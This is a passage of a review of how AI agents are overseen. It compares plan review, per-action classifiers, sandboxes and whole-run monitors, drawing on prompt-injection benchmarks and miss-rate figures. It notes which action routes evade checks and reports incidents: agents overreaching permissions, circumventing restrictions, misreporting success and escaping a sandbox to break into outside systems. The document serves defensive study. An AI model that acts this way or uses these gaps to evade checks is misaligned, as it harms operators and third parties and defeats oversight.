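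The main benchmark, Agent Security Bench, pairs each of 51 legitimate tasks with each of 40 attacker instructions, for a total of 2,040 cases. The attacker's text appears either in a tool's result or, as a deliberately severe test, in the user's request. The table gives averages for agents running on four models: Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1.

| Setup | Attack in a tool result: attacks that succeeded | Attack in a tool result: user tasks completed | Attack in the request: attacks that succeeded | Attack in the request: user tasks completed |
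|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 69.0% | 41.5% | 79.9% | 15.4% |
| TRIAD, guard before training | 5.4% | 26.5% | 5.6% | 26.3% |
| TRIAD, trained guard | 7.8% | 72.7% | 13.0% | 64.5% |

Across both kinds of attack, TRIAD reduced the attack success rate from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised task completion from 28.5% to 68.6%. The untrained guard stopped more attacks than the trained one, but mostly by refusing to continue. A rival guard, TS-Guard, was more extreme. In the same framework, with the Qwen agent, it cut the success rate of attacks in tool results to 4.2%, lower than with the trained guard, but the agent refused 95% of the time and completed 0.6% of the users' tasks.

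Much of the average improvement came from agents that were easy to hijack. With GPT-5.1 and attacks in tool results, TRIAD cut successful attacks from 27.4% to 11.4%, but task completion rose only from 70.4% to 72.8%. Every case in this benchmark contained an attack, so the results don't show how often the guard would disrupt ordinary work.

A second benchmark, AgentHarm, includes both harmless tasks and openly harmful ones that the agent should refuse. With TRIAD, a score that combines helpfulness and safety rose from 62.4 to 80.9 on average, but for GPT-5.1 it fell from 80.3 to 79.7. GPT-5.1 did less harm with TRIAD, so it presumably became less helpful on the harmless tasks.

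TRIAD is only loosely a form of plan review. The guard reads the exact tool call before every action, so it gives up plan review's single considered judgment and adds a delay at each step. It also can't assess how the next step will combine with later ones, because the agent hasn't planned them yet. TRIAD's useful contribution is the "update" verdict, which a per-action check could adopt just as well. After an "update", the guard reached "proceed" or "refuse" within one more round in 93% of cases.

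### When the agent does something else

The main objection to plan review is that agents change course as they learn more, so what they do may differ from the plan the reviewer approved. Claude Code's plan mode doesn't prevent this. When the user approves a plan, the software switches to a permission mode that determines which later actions need a further check. If the user started the session with permission checks bypassed, the approval option switches to a mode with no further prompts, so the plan may be the last thing the user reviews.

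In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents keep to their plans. They had three mid-sized models write plans for household, web and programming tasks, then gave each plan to an ordinary agent loop that was free to depart from it. They report that agents kept the declared structure in 22–45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks. Individual results varied more widely, from 12% for one model on programming tasks to 68% for another on WebArena, a set of web tasks. Agents kept to long plans least often. When a plan had more than ten steps, they kept its structure at most 11% of the time on every benchmark except WebArena, though some of these groups were very small.

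These figures measure whether agents followed their declared steps in order, which is only weak evidence about harm. A run counted as faithful only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, so a harmless swap of two steps was a failure. Extra actions between the steps didn't count against a run, so an agent that followed its plan but also deleted a shared branch would have passed. The study is good evidence that a plan is a poor record of what an agent did.

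Agents' departures from the plan may not be the main cause of failure. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examined failed runs of systems in which one agent plans and another acts. The two agents disagreed at some point about the state of the environment, such as what had already been done, in 85% of these runs, while the acting agent departed from the plan in 31%. Because the study examined only failed runs, these figures don't show how common either problem is overall. They suggest that many plans rest on mistaken beliefs, and a person who approves the plan will often share them.

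One reply is to enforce the plan. Oota and colleagues did this by running each plan in a program built for its type, and success rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on programming tasks. Enforcement reduced the number of tasks completed in the CaMeL results, but the two findings may not conflict, because some of Oota and colleagues' programs let the plan change. One rewrites the remaining steps after each result. Another, the best on household tasks, carries out several candidate plans and keeps the most promising outcome, which doesn't help a reviewer who wants to prevent an irreversible mistake. Enforcing a type of plan can improve an agent's work, but it doesn't ensure that the agent follows the specific steps a reviewer approved.

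*Kaer* (2026) describes a compromise for groups of agents. The planner may revise the plan only when a subtask fails, and it receives the failure report in a fixed template so that hidden instructions have little chance of reaching it. With all three models tested, Kaer was the most secure of the five systems. It completed more tasks than ControlValve, another defence, with two of the models, but the fewest of any system with the third. Agents sometimes reported success when the result was incomplete, so replanning never started.

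The other reply is to ask for approval again when something changes, which requires defining what the first approval covered. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if it is tied to the exact action that runs. An approval that names only a tool, a session or a run offers no such protection, because the agent can reuse it for a different action. This matters for many systems, since 15 of the 21 production agent systems surveyed by Wang and colleagues rely on some kind of approval during the run.

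Several systems from 2026 tie approvals more tightly to what the user approved. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes one that records a payment's recipient and amount when the user approves it, and compares them with the request that leaves the browser. If they differ, the system cancels the payment and asks again. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) introduces EffectMatch, which also cancels an approval when the circumstances change. For example, if a user approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer counts, even though the payment has not changed.

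Software is more complicated than payments because an approved file may depend on other files. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that in 296 of 542 commits (saved sets of changes to a codebase), the approved file stayed the same while files it depended on changed. An agent could not reliably list the dependencies either, giving five different sets for one task.

Re-approval therefore works well where the user approved exact values, such as a recipient and a sum, but most plans are prose. Oota and colleagues' results suggest that if every departure from the plan triggered a new request, most long runs would generate several, and the user would be back to the stream of quick approvals that plan review is supposed to avoid. It makes more sense to ask again only when the agent is about to contact a new recipient, delete something the plan didn't mention or use access the plan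 didn't call for. But a person or a program has to compare each action with the plan to notice these changes, so an approval that binds the agent also needs a check at every action.

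## The case for checking each action before it runs

Apart from what it writes in its replies, an agent can do harm only through its actions. A check on each action can therefore prevent harm without the reviewer having to work out why the agent proposed it. A malicious request, a hidden instruction in a web page and the agent's own bad judgement can all lead to the same delete command, and blocking that command prevents the damage in every case.

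Checking each action also gives the reviewer a specific command to judge. Anthropic describes an internal case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The request was reasonable, and a plan that said "create a billing role" would have looked reasonable too, so the problem was visible only in the command. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Nobody could have reviewed that step in advance, because Claude came up with it after the upload failed. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check on actions, blocked both attempts.

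The drawback is that someone has to judge hundreds of actions in a long run. People do this badly, and in Anthropic's own trial, its auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human approvers did. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a model to do the reviewing, and much of the evidence on per-action review comes from their systems.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code puts every action through the same steps, which Anthropic describes in its manual. It first checks the user's own rules, which can allow particular commands, forbid them, or require a prompt before they run. Auto mode ignores any "allow" rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that covers every command starting with "python". Both companies found that many users had written such rules, which would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

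Next, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory without review. Reviewing every edit would slow routine coding, and users can inspect the edits later through version control. Edits to a few sensitive files, including git's own records and the agent's settings, aren't exempt.

Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action. This includes most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the creation of sub-agents.

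The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier rereads the same material, reasons about it and gives a final verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what an action would do, however innocent the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script. It checks the action against a list of forbidden kinds of action, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside the company, then against a list of exceptions. Finally, it considers whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

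To make these judgements, the classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose, because an agent could argue for its action. It might write that a branch definitely belongs to it, for example, and the classifier might accept that. Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls, since that is where injected instructions usually arrive. (The agent still reads those results, so a separate probe scans them and adds a warning if it finds a likely injection.)

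Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. It caught fewer overeager actions when it also read the prose and the results. It missed the fewest when it read only the tool calls, but then it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

In the chosen design, the classifier lacks some relevant facts. In the branch example, it has the request and the delete command but not the list of branches the agent looked up. It can determine that the command targets a shared server but not who owns the branches.

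When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can continue, but it is told to find a safer approach and not to try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is available, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work. Claude Code also denies an action when Anthropic's server fails to return a verdict.

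### Handing work to a sub-agent

An agent can pass part of its task to a sub-agent, which has its own conversation. In that conversation, the lead agent's instruction takes the place of the user's request, so whatever the lead agent asked for looks authorised to a classifier that relies on the user's messages.

Claude Code therefore checks the delegated task before the sub-agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. The sub-agent's actions then go through the same steps as any others. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews all its work and its report, in case something the sub-agent read hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, the lead agent still receives the report, but with a warning at the top.

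Auto mode therefore combines per-action checks with two other kinds of review. Its check of the delegated task is a form of intake screening, and its check of the finished work is small-scale monitoring of the whole run.

### The March 2026 results and the problem of consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its staff, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The table shows what the second stage adds.

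| | Harmless real calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The trade-off is understandable, because an agent would be tiresome to use if one call in twelve were blocked.

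With only 52 cases behind the 17% figure, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. For instance, it detected a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, but treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission, though the user hadn't mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, it relied too much on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Better detection of dangerous commands would do little to prevent misses like these. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions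 but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Under the current manual, a user who wants to clear a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. "You can force-push" isn't enough, and an approval normally covers one action. These rules seem aimed at the same problem, though they also mean more typing for users who knew what they wanted.

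Auto mode is permissive once the user explicitly asks for something. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, found that it allowed every call tested when the instruction came from the user's own message. This is sensible for a tool that people run on their own projects, but it weakens the claim that a per-action check works whatever the cause of the harm. Auto mode mainly defends against injections, overeagerness and mistakes, so a company still needs to screen requests or vet accounts to guard against malicious users. The classifier is designed never to approve a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even when the user asks for them. To do these things, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

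### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex relies more on the sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Actions inside this boundary run without review, and Auto-review's second agent judges only requests to cross it.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of 3.

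An approval rate of 99% doesn't show how many harmful requests got through, so OpenAI also measured recall, the share of harmful cases that the reviewer stops, on three separate collections:

- It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations.
- It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added injections aimed at deleting or tampering with data, recall fell to 90.2%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly allowed these cases because they weren't serious enough, and researchers often agreed with it.
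- On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark of harmful runs, it reached 96.1%. This counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, so rejecting a harmless step, or a step taken after the damage, would also count.

These figures imply miss rates of roughly 1% to 10%, lower than Anthropic's 17%. But OpenAI's overeager actions were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions, so the comparison is weak evidence of which reviewer is better.

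The two companies also disagree about what a reviewer should read. According to OpenAI, the Codex reviewer receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, but rarely does. A reviewer like this could find out who owns a branch, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written, which is the risk Anthropic wanted to avoid. Anthropic's experiments favoured the narrower input, but only for its own classifier.

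OpenAI warns that Auto-review isn't a security guarantee. In testing, people and AI systems misled the reviewer into approving commands. Auto-review also never checks what happens inside the sandbox, so it won't stop an agent from ruining a file in its own folder.

### What outside tests found

The least favorable result for auto mode comes from an independent test by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined auto mode as it worked in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to clean up git branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The requests differ in how vague they are, how many items they cover and how much damage a mistake would do.

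A fixed rule determines which items each request covers. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812 on a cluster that also contains similarly named jobs, which the agent must leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model compared each action with the rule, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

| | Harmful actions | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions | Harmless actions blocked |
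|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits exempt from the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The exempt file edits account for 44% of the misses, but excluding them lowers the miss rate only from 81% to 70%. The test setup also partly explains these edits. Ji and colleagues used files to stand in for the cluster and the cloud storage, and the agent edited those files directly when it couldn't find the usual command. Editing a local file wouldn't normally delete anything from a real storage service. But some companies do manage their servers through files in the project, and for them the exemption could matter a good deal.

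The 70% is harder to discount, because vague requests to tidy things up are common and the classifier stopped only 5 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions. It tended to notice commands that deleted several remote branches at once and to miss those that deleted a single named branch belonging to somebody else. This is what one would expect from a classifier that never reads the list of branches, since a command shows how many branches it will delete but often not who owns them. The benchmark is still far from ordinary use. It is a stress test that puts authorised and unauthorised items side by side, and more than half of the attempted actions were harmful. Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

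Auto mode only increased the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%. In high-risk settings, such as production systems, it caught more harmful actions but also blocked 35% of the harmless ones, compared with 9% in low-risk settings.

A per-action check made much more difference in another academic test. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, planted misleading instructions in the materials for two coding tasks and ran six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. When the agents skipped permission checks, 95.6% of the harmful effects the researchers looked for occurred. When a separate model reviewed each permission request, 29.2% did. Review also reduced the share of the tasks' legitimate requirements that the agents met, from 95.4% to 77.1%, although Claude Code met slightly more with it. The same reviewer, Qwen3.8-27B, served all six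 agents, so the results are evidence about the general method and don't measure auto mode or Auto-review.

Anthropic arranged the other two tests. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, ran a two-week pilot against auto mode and described it in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). Neither company gives a version number, but Apollo published its account in July 2026. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the project, such as whether a repository is public.

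Apollo repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. But Anthropic doesn't report how many more harmless actions the new classifier blocks, so some of the gain may have come from blocking more actions overall.

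The pilot also raised the question of when to block a risky change. A reviewer can block it when the agent writes it or wait until the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early interrupts work that might never cause harm, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm. Auto mode now checks one such change, an edit to an automated build that would expose a secret, when the agent commits or pushes it. This fits auto mode's exemption for ordinary edits, but preventing the exposure then depends heavily on that one later check.

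Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026, against prompt injections. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. With auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. With Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

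The result reflects the models more than the checks. Without any permission checks, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol without checks, 19.03% succeeded, so Auto-review prevented more than two thirds of the successful attacks. The testers also used their own browser connection, which left out safeguards in the companies' browser products, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures.

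The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and 72 scenarios are too few to rule out success in others. In late August, the software developer Willison (2026) relayed the security researcher Johann Rehberger's report of an injection that worked about 80% of the time against Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison still thinks auto mode is better than constantly asking for confirmation, but he notes that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial.

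### Actions that never reach the check

Even a very accurate classifier will miss actions that never reach it, such as the file edits in AmPermBench. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, November 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight designs for placing a check, and identifies which routes each design covers. The table shows four of the designs.

| Where the check is | Routes it always covers, out of 15 | What it can read |
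|---|---|---|
| A gateway in front of tool servers reached over the web | 1 | The full content of each request |
| A gateway in front of local tool servers as well | 3 | The full content of each request |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | The tool, its inputs and the session |
| The kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | Low-level events, such as a program opening a file |

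Auto mode belongs in the third row. It can read what it needs to judge whether an action fits the task, but it covers only a third of the routes. A check in the kernel covers nearly all of them but has very little information for making that judgment. It can record that a program opened a file, but not which tool call or task was responsible, and it also records the activity of unrelated programs.

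Every design that doesn't use the kernel misses five routes by which an agent can act. One is a background process that keeps working after the tool call that started it has returned. The reviewer can judge the command that starts the process, but not what the process does afterward. Another is a job that the agent leaves with a scheduler to run later. Combining a gateway with the agent's own permission system doesn't help, because neither covers these routes.

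Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 scripted actions through working versions of the eight designs and compared each check's records with an independent record from the kernel. A gateway and the agent's permission system together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, the kernel product they tested, also checked seven actions and missed eight, including every tool call. So although a kernel check could in principle cover the 13 routes in the table, a real product may cover far fewer.

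The scripted actions used only 4 of the 15 routes, so most of the table is based on analysis of the designs. An action also counts as "checked" if it passed through a checkpoint, even if the verdict was wrong. Even so, a company that buys a tool to "check every action" should probably ask which actions the tool can reach.

This is a good argument for putting a sandbox underneath the reviewer, as Codex does by default. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits while a command runs, so they hold even if the reviewer misunderstood the command. Claude Code users can also combine its sandbox with auto mode.

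### Judging an action without its context

The main objection to per-action review is that a single command often doesn't contain enough information to judge it. Letting the reviewer read everything the agent has read would supply some of the missing facts, but would also expose the reviewer to injected instructions.

One solution is for the software to collect some facts itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now runs git's status command and reports to the classifier whether there is any. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. An attacker has little influence over facts gathered this way, but the developers must anticipate which ones will matter.

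Another solution is to check an action's provenance, meaning where each part of it came from. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a guard that puts each action that would change something through three tests:

1. The tool must suit the step that the agent is trying to carry out. If the user asks to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends money to Daniel fails.
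2. Each value that ought to have a source must follow from the user's request or an earlier result. The match needn't be exact, so $1,700 is acceptable if the user owes two months' rent at $850. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
3. No other action may fit the request equally well. A model looks for alternatives without being told which action the agent proposed, so that it doesn't simply justify that choice.

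The third test should catch the branch deletion, because deleting only the local branches would fit the request equally well. The guard would then block the command, and the agent could ask which branches to delete.

She and colleagues tested 11 models with this guard and with a plain prompt asking whether an action was misaligned. On 148 runs in which the agent had mostly acted on an incomplete request, the guard cut the average miss rate from 44.3% to 2.1%. On 62 runs of office tasks with a wider mix of errors, it cut the rate from 32.4% to 18.7%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with the guard on the office tasks, though the differences could be chance. The method seems most useful for noticing that a request is ambiguous and for improving the judgements of weaker models.

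The guard also interrupted 13.0% of the office runs that the agent had completed successfully, compared with 31.2% for the plain prompt. That is a big improvement, but these runs averaged only about two steps, and interruptions at that rate would be hard to tolerate in a run of several hundred steps. Some of the interruptions may have been justified, since an agent can succeed by correctly guessing what an ambiguous request meant. The guard averaged 3.6 model calls per case and took about 3 to 7.5 seconds on two of the smaller models.

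She and colleagues studied honest errors and did not cover prompt injection. This matters because their second test requires a value to have a source, but not a trustworthy one. If an attacker's email tells the agent to send a file to a certain address, that address has a clear source and passes the test. A provenance check meant to stop injections would need something like CaMeL's rules on where outside data may go.

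Provenance also doesn't help when the user asks for a command without knowing what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases that auto mode allowed. In one, the user told the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of its effects. In both cases the report showed the damage, and the agent found a safe way to finish the job. The typical approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019.

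A rehearsal like this works for files and databases that the sandbox can copy. An email or a payment would be much harder to rehearse, because its effect depends on people and systems outside the sandbox. The report also covers only one command, so it can't reveal harm that builds up over several.

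## The case for watching the whole run

Some problems don't show in any single action. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent comparing two methods of training a model. The agent tried the first method once and then tried 167 settings of the second. It recommended the second because its best result was more accurate (89.6% against 85.4%). Each experiment was harmless, so a check on every action would have had nothing to block. The comparison was unfair because the second method had 167 chances to do well and the first had only one, which a reviewer could notice only by looking at all the experiments together.

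A whole-run monitor looks for patterns across an agent's steps. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety checks for long runs, describes evidence of harm that is compositional, delayed or sparse. Several signs may matter only in combination, a later step may change the meaning of an earlier one, or a few signs may lie far apart in a long record. Intent is also easier to judge over many steps. One attempt to open a forbidden file could be a mistake, but an agent that tries a new route after every refusal is probably acting deliberately.

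A monitor that reports later, without pausing the agent, can also use a slower and stronger model, read everything the agent read, and go over the record twice. Auto mode's classifier, by contrast, gives most of its verdicts without reasoning because the agent is waiting. A false alarm from the later monitor still requires someone to read the run, but it doesn't interrupt the agent's work.

The drawback of judging a run only after it ends is that the verdict comes too late to prevent anything, as *PASTABench* (2026), which tests guards on sequences of actions, points out.

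### OpenAI's monitors in March, July and August 2026

A developer can review a session after it ends, run a live monitor that can pause the session, or run a very lightweight detector all the time and start a more intensive investigation when it detects something. OpenAI used all three during 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July system, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August system.

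| | March | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Review after the session | Live monitor | Cheap detectors that escalate |
| Coverage | 99.9% of internal coding-agent traffic | A long-running model in limited internal use | Reinforcement-learning training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all tool use by Astra, a newer model |
| Speed | People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes | The monitor can pause a session in progress | The target is an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern |
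| Who responds | Human reviewers | The user | Safety, security and research teams, for the most serious alerts |
| What happens to the agent | It has usually finished | It waits for the user's decision | The teams should pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

The March monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. It read everything the agent had seen and done, and the agent's reasoning. It flagged all the cases that employees had reported independently, plus others they hadn't. That is encouraging, but it is not a hard test, because employees report only what they notice.

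The August system starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. When a classifier flags something, automated investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events, with each stage using more compute than the last. This is much like auto mode's two-stage classifier, except that the agent keeps working during the investigation. OpenAI says the system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors.

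Who responds to an alert also matters. The user knows what the task was supposed to achieve, but wants it finished and may resume a session too readily. A security team is less likely to do that, but it has to work out what the agent was doing and why. Neither the July nor the August post reports how many alerts the monitors raise or how many are false, so it's hard to tell whether responders have time to investigate them properly.

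### Why OpenAI paused a long-running model

The July monitor was a response to the behaviour of an internal OpenAI model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to the model. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't revealed this behaviour, so the company paused access.

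Before restoring it, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added the live monitor. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity.

This is weak evidence about how well the monitor works. OpenAI gives no counts, so "considerably more" could describe very different catch rates. The company also notes that a replayed agent won't always repeat its misbehaviour, because models behave somewhat randomly and the environment was imperfectly reconstructed. If the agent behaves well, the monitor has nothing to catch. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether the replayed model had already received the extra training, which would also affect how often it misbehaved. And because OpenAI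 designed the safeguards after studying these failures, the replay provides little evidence of how well they would work against unfamiliar ones.

In one of the "low-severity" misses, the agent issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out, so the harm was small, but a monitor that misses such a command once could miss it again when it works. Whether the miss was low-severity therefore depends on whether severity is defined by actual or potential harm.

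OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It also said it had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, objects that a company that keeps patching the latest failure is sitting on a time bomb. That is a fair criticism of evaluations built from past incidents, but it applies less to a monitor that reads a whole run and assesses what the agent is trying to do, which could in principle recognise a failure nobody has listed.

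### A monitor that wasn't running

In a more serious incident that July, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment during internal security evaluations and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitors for agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the security alert that led to OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July.

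OpenAI says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its monitoring. The company also ran Auto-review on some of the runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, so a per-action check would have helped too. The incident is a better argument for having some check in place than for any particular kind.

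A warning also doesn't help unless somebody acts on it. An OpenAI team had noticed related behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. The 30-minute deadline for responders seems designed for the same problem, because it makes pausing the default when people are unsure.

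### Finding choices that users weren't shown

Users also need to know about choices that break no rule but that they might have made differently, such as the lopsided comparison of training methods. Sun, Yan and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test whether monitors can find these choices. One part uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that most needed the user's confirmation, citing the evidence.

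Given the raw record, the eight models tested cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions, although they were told that every session contained such a decision. The researchers also used software, without a model, to group each request with the agent's actions and replies and then sort these groups by task. This raised the range to 37–61%.

For three of the models, the average share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third of the raw records to 42% in the longest third. With the reorganised records, the same three models still failed to identify the decision properly in 55 to 59 of the 100 sessions, even though the records contained the evidence every time. Access to the whole run is therefore only a potential advantage, because a monitor may read the relevant passage and not recognise why it matters.

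A separate test added sessions with nothing the user needed to know. The table shows how often each monitor reported that the user should be told something.

| Monitor | Raw record: decision present | Raw record: no such decision | Reorganised: decision present | Reorganised: no such decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

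With the raw record, the monitors barely distinguished the two kinds of session. Luna flagged nearly everything, so its high detection rate is worth little.

These results probably understate what a good monitor can do. The models ran with reasoning off or set to low, whereas OpenAI's March monitor was a reasoning model. The reference answers also depend on what users happened to object to, and each percentage in the table is based on only 50 sessions.

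In a small trial, Sun, Yan and colleagues connected their software to Codex and had the agent review its own work at set points during five research tasks. Codex missed the main problem in all five tasks without the reviews and disclosed it in all five with them. In a task comparing training methods, it kept the better-performing method but told the user that the comparison wasn't fair because the number of attempts was unequal. In another, it found that some of its extra training data came from the test data, and went back to the original version. Each task was run only once with the reviews and once without, so the trial shows that the method can work but not how often it will.

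Review after the session works well for these choices, because a user who learns that a comparison was unfair can usually repeat it before relying on the result.

### Stepping in before an irreversible action

Refunds and emails need earlier review. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested a live supervisor that reads the run so far but pauses the agent only before irreversible actions. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop. Whenever an agent was about to issue a refund, cancel an order, email a customer, adjust the stock or declare the task complete, the supervisor could let it proceed or, at most once per run, replace the action with another. An average run had 17 of these checkpoints.

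Because the shop was simulated, the researchers could measure each intervention's effect. They restored the exact state before the action, carried out the supervisor's replacement action, and let the same agent continue five times. They then did the same with the agent's original action. The difference in success rates is the intervention's effect, after accounting for the agent's chance of recovering by itself.

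The supervisors watched 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. In a second test, the researchers gave models the full record of each of the 62 failed runs, told them it had failed, and asked for one correction. The table shows the gain in success rate on those 62 runs, in percentage points.

| Supervisor | Gain from live intervention | Gain from correction in hindsight | Successful runs interrupted, out of 25 | Tokens written per checkpoint |
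|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 47.1 | 2 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | Not tested | 3 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 1 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 37.1 | 8 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 45.2 | 3 | 1,008 |

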